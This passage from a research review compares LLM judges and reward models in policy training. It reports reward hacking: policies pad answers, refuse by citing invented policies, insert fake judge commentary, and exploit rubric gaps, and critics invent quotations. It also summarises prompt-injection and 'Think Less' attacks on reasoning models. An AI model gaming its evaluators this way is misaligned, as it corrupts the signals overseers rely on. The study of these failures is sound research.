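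Raychev and colleagues then checked the ranking with another judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It compared the best answer-only and reasoning snapshots on 40 prompts in each of two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The answer-only snapshots won 42 of the 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The researchers call this inconclusive because either could be slightly better.

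The audit is more informative about the size of the lead. If the gold ratings had carried over to the second judge, the answer-only side should have won about 69% of comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with the 14-billion-parameter ones. It won 17 of 40 (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). Its advantage, if there was one at all, was therefore much smaller under the second judge than under the gold judge, even though the second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model. The second judge used different criteria, which may explain part of the difference.

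### Why the two rankings differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons in writing | Trained Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts only |
| Usual form of verdict | Grade from 0 to 9 | Better of two |
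| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |

The most important difference between the studies is how the reasoning judges learned. Those in the story experiments had no reasoning to imitate, so they most resemble the judges that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO only, which policies also exploited. Both studies therefore indicate that a judge can learn to reach accurate verdicts through reasoning and still be exploitable, and that static accuracy is a poor guide to which judge will train the better policy.

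It is still unclear whether answer-only judges are better than reasoning judges trained on verdicts alone. Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges were usually better, while Liu and colleagues found that both kinds failed. The comparison of story judges also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning.

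The gold judges may explain much of the rest. In each study, the gold judge gave its highest ratings to policies trained against the judges most like itself. gpt-oss-120b rated highest the policies trained against judges that had imitated its long reasoning. The story gold judge, a Qwen3 model trained to give verdicts without reasoning, rated highest the policies trained against smaller Qwen3 models that had been trained the same way. Errors that similar judges share could produce this pattern.

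Raychev and colleagues propose a specific version of this, in which fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when stories become unlike those in the training data. The answer-only judges and the gold judge may share those preferences. They suggest comparing the gold judge with its original model on stories from early and late in policy training. A more direct test would be to swap the gold judges, so that a reasoning judge rates the story policies and an answer-only judge rates the others. If each ranking reversed, the apparent advantage would come from the choice of gold judge rather than the format of the judge used in training.

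The refusals took 700 to 1,000 steps to become common, so a 460-step story run might have ended before the policy found a comparable trick. This difference in training length matters less than it would if steps were comparable across the studies, but GRPO used eight responses per prompt and online DPO used two. The policies trained against reasoning judges in the story study had also begun to decline, so a longer run would have had to reverse that decline to change the ranking.

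The algorithms may have affected which exploits the policies found. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, which gives more chances to sample a rare trick and reinforce it, and their main runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The story experiments used DPO, whose $\beta$ limits that movement, and discarded contradictory verdicts, which removes some of the judge's errors before they reach the policy. These differences would all make an extreme strategy, such as refusing every request, less likely in the story experiments, though neither study tests their effects.

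The task could also matter. A judge scoring responses to general instructions can often check something concrete, such as whether an essay reaches 350 words, while a judge scoring stories relies more on taste. A written check may therefore help less with stories. But the refusals show that a long written check can also give a false claim more influence, and they fooled GPT-4.1 on creative writing prompts too.

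### Comparisons with scalar reward models

Neither study includes a scalar reward model. Answer-only judges are the closest substitute, but their results may not apply to scalar models because the two can generalize differently. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained one of each on the same preference pairs. The scalar model was more accurate on held-out pairs from the same collection, and the answer-only judge was more accurate on RewardBench.

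*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar model with a reasoning judge on Chinese creative writing. Both started from human preference data, with the scalar model learning from about 200,000 pairs. The judge first learned to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning on cases where Claude's verdict was correct, and was then trained with GRPO on writing pairs from a filtered set of about 10,000. The scalar model was more accurate, choosing the preferred text in 64.7% of held-out creative writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the judge.

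The policies ranked in the opposite order. Both started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The gold judge was a separate scalar model trained on human preferences over the test prompts.

| Policy | Gold score | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Trained with scalar model | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained with reasoning judge | 3.84 | 8.29 |

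Early in training, some of the scalar-trained policy's responses turned into gibberish. This policy still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, which Jia and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Its responses were 45% longer on average than those of the policy trained against the reasoning judge. Needless explanation and self-praise made up about 22% of their length, compared with 4% for the other policy. This padding is direct evidence of exploitation that doesn't depend on the gold judge's scores. The gold judge was a scalar model, so similarity to it can't easily explain why the reasoning judge did better.

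But the policies were also trained with different algorithms. GRPO used the scalar model's scores as rewards. The reasoning judge compared every response in a group with one chosen at random, and the reward was +1 for beating it and −1 otherwise. The researchers dropped prompts where nearly all the comparisons had the same result. Any of these choices could have made exploitation harder. For example, a win-or-lose reward gives a policy nothing extra for raising an already high score.

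The difference was much smaller when training began from a model that already followed instructions. The policy trained with the reasoning judge got a gold score of 3.93, compared with 3.69 for the scalar-trained policy. In a human comparison on 166 prompts, raters preferred the reasoning-judge policy on 28 and the scalar-trained policy on 18, and saw no difference on the other 120. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five. The scalar model's severe failure may therefore depend on starting from an untrained policy.

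Judges also outperformed scalar models in other comparisons, but the cause is hard to isolate. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) report that their reasoning judge outperformed scalar and answer-only baselines in policy training, but it had also learned from a large amount of additional unlabeled data. *SHE* (2025) describes a model that rates how well products match shoppers' searches. Adding a scalar reward model to its training raised its F1 score, an accuracy measure, from 77.04 to 77.31, while adding a judge raised it to 77.66. The gap is small, and the task is much narrower than writing essays or giving advice.

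In *RRC*, the most closely matched comparison, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar models and reasoning judges from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 human preference labels. The judges also learned from people's written reasons for those preferences, which the scalar models couldn't use. The researchers then used each scalar model and judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The table gives each trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.4% before GRPO.

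| Source of reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Judge with reasoning, probability of winning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Judge without reasoning, probability of winning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Judge with reasoning, number of wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |

In the middle two rows, the reward is the probability the judge assigns to a response beating a reference response from the same policy. Policies trained against judges did slightly better than those trained against scalar models, but reasoning made little difference. It lowered the win rate by one point with the smaller judge and raised it by 0.7 points with the larger one. Wang and colleagues explain that after writing out its reasons, a judge often assigns a probability close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response gets nearly the same reward as a much better one.

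In the last row, the judge compares the responses in a group, and each response's reward depends on how many others it beats. This raised the win rate by about five points with the smaller judge and three with the larger. The main results don't include a scalar model whose scores were converted to rankings in the same way, so the improvement may come from ranking more than from reasoning.

These numbers also provide little evidence about overoptimization, because the researchers saved each policy every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. A policy that peaked early and then collapsed could therefore get the same score as one that stayed at its peak.

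## What more judge computation buys and what it costs

Developers can use more computation for judging by having the judge reason for longer, sampling and combining several verdicts, using a larger judge, or adding a second model that criticizes the response. In the controlled studies, longer reasoning and larger judges usually raised the peak gold score, though a high gold score didn't always mean better responses. The clearest evidence that extra computation reduces exploitation comes from training a critic alongside the policy on math problems with an answer key.

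### Sampling several verdicts

Sampling a reasoning judge more than once adds information because it can reach a different verdict each time, whereas a scalar model always gives the same response the same score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge. It first writes principles suited to the prompt and the responses, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. For the ibuprofen question, one sample might list drug safety and clarity as principles, while another lists tone and practicality.

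Voting adds up the scores that response $i$ receives over $k$ samples:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

With 32 samples the total can range from 32 to 320, so two responses that would both have scored 7 can get different totals. The researchers also trained a filter, a scalar model that predicts whether a sampled critique reached the right verdict and discards the half it rates lowest.

The table shows the judge's average accuracy, in percent, on four test sets.

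| Verdicts combined | Plain voting | Voting with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | – |
| 1, always taking the likeliest token | 69.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Taking 32 votes adds 3.1 points over one random sample, but only 1.1 over one verdict made from the most likely tokens, which takes the same computation as a random sample. The filter adds more than the extra votes do. Even with 32 votes and the filter, the judge scored 63.2% on the test set of right and wrong answers, while a scalar model trained from the same base model scored 66.7%.

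With 32 votes, the judge matched a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning, on only 50,000 filtered examples. It also activates only about 37 billion parameters per token, so 32 samples from the smaller model take roughly 23 times as much arithmetic as one sample of the same length from the larger one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured all these gains on fixed test sets and left policy training to future work. Voting may help less in training. Suppose a judge's score on sample $j$ is $Q + b + \varepsilon_j$, where $Q$ is the response's quality, $b$ is the judge's average error on that response and $\varepsilon_j$ is random variation between samples. Averaging 32 samples cuts the random part to about 18% of its size but leaves $b$ unchanged. A policy can learn to exploit $b$, but not variation that changes with every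 sample, so an exploit raises the expected score by as much with 32 samples as with one.

Majority voting can make a judge's errors more frequent. If a judge accepts an empty phrase 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 84% of the time. The filter could help because it changes which verdicts count, but nobody has tested it against a policy in training.

### Longer reasoning under attack

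The best-known evidence that longer reasoning helps a model resist manipulation comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., January 2025), which tested attacks on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, for example, or give the correct answer plus one. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. In a separate test, human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make o1-preview break a content policy at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

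Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could get harmful information by rewording the request until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy, and this worked within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Judging criteria also vary in ambiguity. For example, it is easier to determine whether a response warns about bleeding than whether it is helpful. If the result also holds for judges, extra reasoning should protect narrow criteria better than broad ones.

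The later paper *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as Qwen3 also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but that longer reasoning made them less robust if the intermediate steps were exposed. This reversal probably matters little for a policy that receives only the judge's score, but it could matter if developers also give the policy the judge's written reasons.

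*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. Extra reasoning may therefore help a judge less during policy training, which tends to move responses away from the judge's training data.

Training also applies far more pressure than these attacks. One of the automated attackers in the OpenAI tests had at most 25 attempts per target. A policy in training that writes 1,024 responses per step for 1,200 steps gets about 1.2 million attempts, and each score changes its later responses. The gold judge was reasoning at its highest setting when it accepted invented policies as real.

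An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "Think Less" attack and found that it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A judge's reasoning can also shrink during policy training, as it did in the most informative experiment on critics.

### A critic trained alongside the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems against an AI judge (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training and never saw the answer key. On its own, it solved 67% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

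In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The researchers sampled eight verdicts, each with written reasoning, and used the share that accepted the solution as the reward. The policy exploited this judge despite its combination of reasoning and voting, and the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. During training, the judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. It isn't clear whether the shorter checks caused the judge's errors or whether persuasive solutions caused both.

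Debate adds a critic. The same policy, given different prompts, writes a solution as the solver and a critique of that solution as the critic. The judge reads both. If the judge accepts the solution in a share $r$ of its verdicts, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$, so when six of eight verdicts accept, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The critic's reward rises when it points out errors that the judge would otherwise miss, and it can learn to expose new exploits as the solver finds them.

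| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much the policy could have learned with a reliable reward. Debate recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. In absolute terms the gain is about two percentage points. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure four, but the answer-key figure comes from a single run, which makes the 45% less certain than the two points.

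More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while it declined in the baseline. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the answer key for much longer. Developers can't see when quality peaks on tasks without an answer key, so they benefit from a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right step.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. One critique slowed the exploitation, and adding a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With both, the policy came close to the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and one critique. Arguments from the stronger policy can therefore partly replace the judge's reasoning. With the normal judge, the rebuttal did not help.

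The arguments were often poor. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and solvers replied in capital letters. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but this left less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critic. They cite a similar experiment on easier problems, in which critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

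In preliminary tests, critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, so the benefit seems to come from training the critic against the solver. Even a trained critic can have trouble persuading the judge. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

All of this concerns math, where a critic can point to a specific wrong step. In the warfarin case, a critic could easily and correctly point out that the answer never mentions bleeding. But a critic can nearly always find something to object to in an essay, and the judge has no reliable way to tell a serious flaw from a clever complaint. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks the most important open question.

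### Tokens, GPUs and hours

A judge's workload grows with the number of responses and the number of tokens it generates for each one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the low-effort judge generated an average of 43 tokens per response, and the high-effort judge generated 982. For 1,024 responses, that is about 44,000 tokens per training step for the low-effort judge and 1.0 million for the high-effort one. Over 1,200 steps, the totals are about 53 million and 1.2 billion. These figures assume that the reported batch size of 1,024 counts responses. If it counts prompts, the totals are eight times larger, because each prompt had eight responses.

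Sampling several verdicts per solution multiplies the judge's computation again. At the start of the debate experiment's baseline run, the judge wrote eight verdicts of 3,000 words each, or 24,000 words, for one solution. Debate adds the critic's hidden reasoning and a visible critique of at most about 150 words, which is a small part of the total computation. Debate's larger drawback is slower training, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

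The next table lists published hardware and times for training judges and policies on Nvidia A100 GPUs. GPU-hours are the product of the two preceding columns.

| Job | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 128 | 34.8 | 4,450 |
| Training a reasoning judge, imitation (Liu and colleagues) | 8 | 20–30 | 160–240 |
| Training the same judge, GRPO | 32 | 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
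| Training a policy for 1,200 steps | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |
| Running the reasoning judge meanwhile | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |

Judging took half of the hardware in the policy runs. Developers train a judge once, but they have to run it every time they train a policy. GRPO used most of the compute for training the judge and mainly reduced malformed outputs, so enforcing the format in a less compute-intensive way might save much of it. Judges that compare responses in pairs take several times more compute to run.

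A stronger commercial judge can be too expensive to use in training. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hardest cases, and judging the full test set once with it cost about $100. GPT-5.5 was right on 67.3% and cost about $45. The best judge costing less than $3 was right on 57.0%.

On the full test set, a judge 42 times cheaper was only about three percentage points less accurate. For policy training, accuracy on the hard cases matters more.

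### A small reasoning judge or a larger answer-only one

Reasoning doesn't always make a judge more expensive than the alternative, because a developer could spend the same computation on a larger answer-only judge. A language model with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. If a judge reads $L$ tokens and writes $T$, the cost is about

$$C \approx 2N(L + T).$$

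If the instructions, prompt and response total 1,500 tokens, an answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters needs about 42 trillion operations. An 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 982 tokens of reasoning needs about 40 trillion, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes the same amount needs 20 trillion. If the input is only 500 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter judge needs fewer operations than the 8-billion-parameter one, 14 trillion compared with 24 trillion.

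Even for the same amount of arithmetic, the reasoning judge takes longer to return a verdict and usually uses its hardware less efficiently, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another.

The two controlled studies still disagree when the judges use roughly equal computation. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge gave higher scores to policies trained with the smaller reasoning judges, though its high scores ended up going to refusals. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, the best policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge was 212 Elo points ahead of the best one trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. That gap means the gold judge, also answer-only, would prefer the first policy in about 77% of matches.

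For math with reference answers, the option that uses less compute may also be safer. The discriminative verifier that held up in training for Huang and colleagues has twice as many parameters as their reasoning judge, but it probably takes less compute to run because it writes no reasoning.

### Ways to spend less

Some savings reduce waiting without changing the judge's verdicts. *SeekJudge* (2026) studies policies that operate a computer, where one attempt can take many steps. In its training runs, waiting for the judge took up most of the time not spent running the policy or the computer environment. *SeekJudge* therefore runs the judge during the policy's attempts instead of only after each one ends. This shortens each training step, but the judge still writes the same number of tokens.

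Developers can also share the judge's work between responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest writing the principles for each prompt in advance and storing them, as developers already do with many rubrics. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that scores a whole group of responses in one call, so eight responses need one chain of reasoning instead of eight. Dropping the reasoning would save more computation, but it lowered this judge's accuracy from 81.9% to 73.9% on a test of how well judges follow stated principles. When a judge scores responses together, each response can also influence the others' scores.

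Rules that take little compute can handle the easy cases before they reach the judge. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, the judge rechecks only the answers that a program rejects, and the original reasoning judge added just 25.7% to training time.

This order saves money but doesn't protect the judge. The policy exploited the fine-tuned version of the judge by answering "{", and that answer fails the program's check and goes straight to the judge. Rules that reject responses, like the one Rahman and colleagues used against appended problems, protect the judge better. If such a rule runs first, the judge also has fewer responses to read.

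On open-ended tasks, few rules can accept a response outright, but a scalar model can screen responses first. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a scheme in which a reward model that needs little compute scores every case, and only the cases it is uncertain about go to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. With the same number of judge calls, this scheme outperformed sending cases at random, both on reward-model benchmarks and in policy training. The comparison counts only judge calls, so it omits the small amount of compute used to estimate uncertainty.

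Routing works only if the weaker model has low confidence when it is wrong. The discriminative verifier that gave a 0.999 probability to a solution with the wrong price would not have sent that solution to the stronger judge. A policy could learn to produce responses that the weaker model scores highly and with confidence, and these would never reach the judge. Developers could guard against this by also sending the judge a small random sample of the confident cases. This would use some calls less efficiently on a fixed benchmark, but it could reveal an exploit that routing by uncertainty alone would miss.

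## How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can earn rubric reward it doesn't deserve because the judge makes a mistake or because the rubric leaves something out. Suppose the ibuprofen answer tells the user's father to "be careful with other medicines", and the judge credits it with warning about serious bleeding. A better judge would catch that mistake. But if the answer does warn about bleeding and also invents a safe dose of ibuprofen for people on warfarin, even a perfect judge couldn't penalize the invented dose, because no criterion mentions doses.

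A final score can't show whether a policy exploited the judge's errors or the rubric's omissions. To find judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had stronger judges regrade the same responses against the same rubrics. To find omissions, they had those stronger judges compare responses without the rubric.

### How much new credit is undeserved

The researchers trained four policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge for one policy and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong training judge for the other. The gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Judged against the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's responses, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. The strong judge wrongly credited about 5% in each domain.

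A rising training reward mixes real improvement with exploitation. To tell them apart, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. At each checkpoint it equals

$$E = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N},$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 50%.

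| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit given in training was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with the undeserved share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points. Raychev and colleagues had found that larger policies peaked sooner against a reasoning judge, but here policy size made little difference to the undeserved share.

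The starting levels are harder to interpret than the rise. A judge that is inconsistent on a criterion will sometimes credit it by chance, and the measure counts each such verdict as new credit. Part of the initial 39% is therefore probably due to an unreliable judge rather than a policy that has learned to exploit it. The same is probably true of part of the strong judge's flat 15–21%, which Mahmoud and colleagues interpret as exploitation that better judging reduces but doesn't eliminate.

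The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, so less of the new credit is deserved. That seems to have happened in the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* avoids this problem with a related measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects, but that measure doesn't isolate what the policy has recently learned.

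HealthBench scores support the contrast between the judges. The medical policy trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge rose from 21.4% to 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

The panel is a less reliable reference than its members' reputation suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on other responses, using a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. In medicine, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The panel members matched the experts about as well as the strong training judge did, so they aren't always right when they disagree with it. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the exploitation rate a more conservative estimate, but it can't remove errors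 that all three members share.

### Partial credit, inferred content and loose matching

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judges gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained each mistake in one sentence, and the researchers grouped these explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
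|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 36.0% | Warns about serious bleeding and names two signs of it | Warns about serious bleeding but names no signs |
| Inferred content | 34.6% | Says that her father should not take ibuprofen | Some painkillers don't mix well with blood thinners |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause stomach bleeding | Ibuprofen can upset the stomach |

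In all three examples the judge marks the criterion as met. In nearly all cases of partial credit, the criterion had two conditions and the response satisfied only one. Judges made this error even though their instructions told them to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it. Inferred content includes cases where the response makes the main claim but omits a reason or qualification that the criterion requires. In cases of loose matching, the judge most often checked only that the response was on the right topic.

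The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training or between domains. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking rubrics with a language model. Some of the similarity could arise because one small model sorted all the descriptions into the same broad categories.

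These exploits are much harder to notice than a master key or a refusal that cites an invented policy. A policy that earns credit this way writes long, relevant answers that touch on many subjects without stating what the criteria ask for. Someone reading a sample of the responses would probably notice nothing odd unless they checked them against the rubric line by line.

### When the rubric score rises and the answer gets worse

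A strong judge gives less undeserved credit, but it can only apply the rubric it receives. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

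The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Because the same models gave both sets of verdicts, a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

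Training with a weak judge lowered overall quality more than training with a strong one. In medicine, quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. But when the judges had no rubric, even the science policy trained with the strong judge beat its original model in only 37.6% of comparisons.

However, these judges still had criteria. Their instructions defined five qualities, including conciseness, and called for scoring a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That standard is sensible, but it closely describes what was wrong with the trained policy. The factual correctness scale also counts total errors rather than errors per claim, so a response three times as long with the same error rate gets a lower rating. A user who wanted a thorough answer might penalize the extra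 length less than the judges did, but no people compared the two sets of responses.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, which the policy hadn't trained on. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 57% when it didn't. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so the trained policy's higher score there doesn't rule out a decline in qualities those rubrics don't cover.

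### Rubrics mostly list what to include

One possible reason is that the medical rubrics mostly reward responses for containing something. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check, and criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The rest of the 90.2% was for lists of items, topics to mention, safety disclaimers, and style. Only 8.6% of the weight was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

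A rubric writer who knows the warfarin case can list the facts that a good answer contains, perhaps ten of them, but would have to anticipate an unlimited number of ways to get it wrong. An answer could give a wrong dose, recommend another drug that also causes bleeding, cite a trial that never took place, or bury the warning under advice about knee exercises.

A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers all factual errors, but the judge then has to check every claim from its own knowledge, which is the problem rubrics were meant to solve. A yes-or-no criterion also limits the penalty, because false claims after the first don't lower the score any further. Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for facts to include and 1 point for making no errors. A short, accurate answer that earns 3 points for its facts gets 4 out of 10, while a long answer that earns 6 points for its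 facts but makes four false claims gets 6 out of 10.

The trained policy changed as these incentives would suggest. The weighted share of criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

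Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training and found that responses that met more inclusion criteria also made more claims and more false claims. The share of claims that were false barely changed with the number of criteria met, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly by saying more. They stress that these are correlations, and they didn't test the explanation directly by training a policy on rubrics with more weight on things to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues had earlier found that removing negative criteria left their policy's HealthBench score unchanged, which gives some reason for doubt. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to inclusion, so the score might not have reflected the harm.

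Criteria can also conflict. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the term "criterion bleeding" for cases where a policy gains on one criterion at another's expense, for example by refusing harmless requests to raise its safety score. The survey groups this with padding and repeating the rubric's keywords, and describes the grouping as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

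*CARE* rewrites flawed criteria and adds missing ones during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It relies on a policy writing much better responses when the rubric is in its instructions. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy a reward of 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubric's criteria, the responses it writes without the rubric should come to resemble those it writes with it.

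To measure this, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric. The gap is the average difference,

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right),$$

where $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the average log-probability per token with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity without it. If a response averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy depends less on seeing the rubric. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

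The gap correlated with the panel's reward in all four runs, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both mostly rise will correlate well anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The weak judges' own reward could not be used to detect that peak, since it was highest at or near the end of training.

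The signal was a good guide to when to stop training, though stopping at the wrong time did little harm in these runs. For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, whether or not the rubric describes a good answer, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. When the policy was trained with the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the panel preferred the original model's responses when it judged without the rubric.

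### Planting a bias to see when policies find it

A judge can also have general tastes that raise a response's score whatever the criteria say. Real judges have many of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that plants one known bias at a time. One judge grades the response against the rubric, and another checks it for the planted feature. The policy's reward is

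$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can watch the clean score separately, so they know when the policy starts to gain from the feature instead of from better responses.

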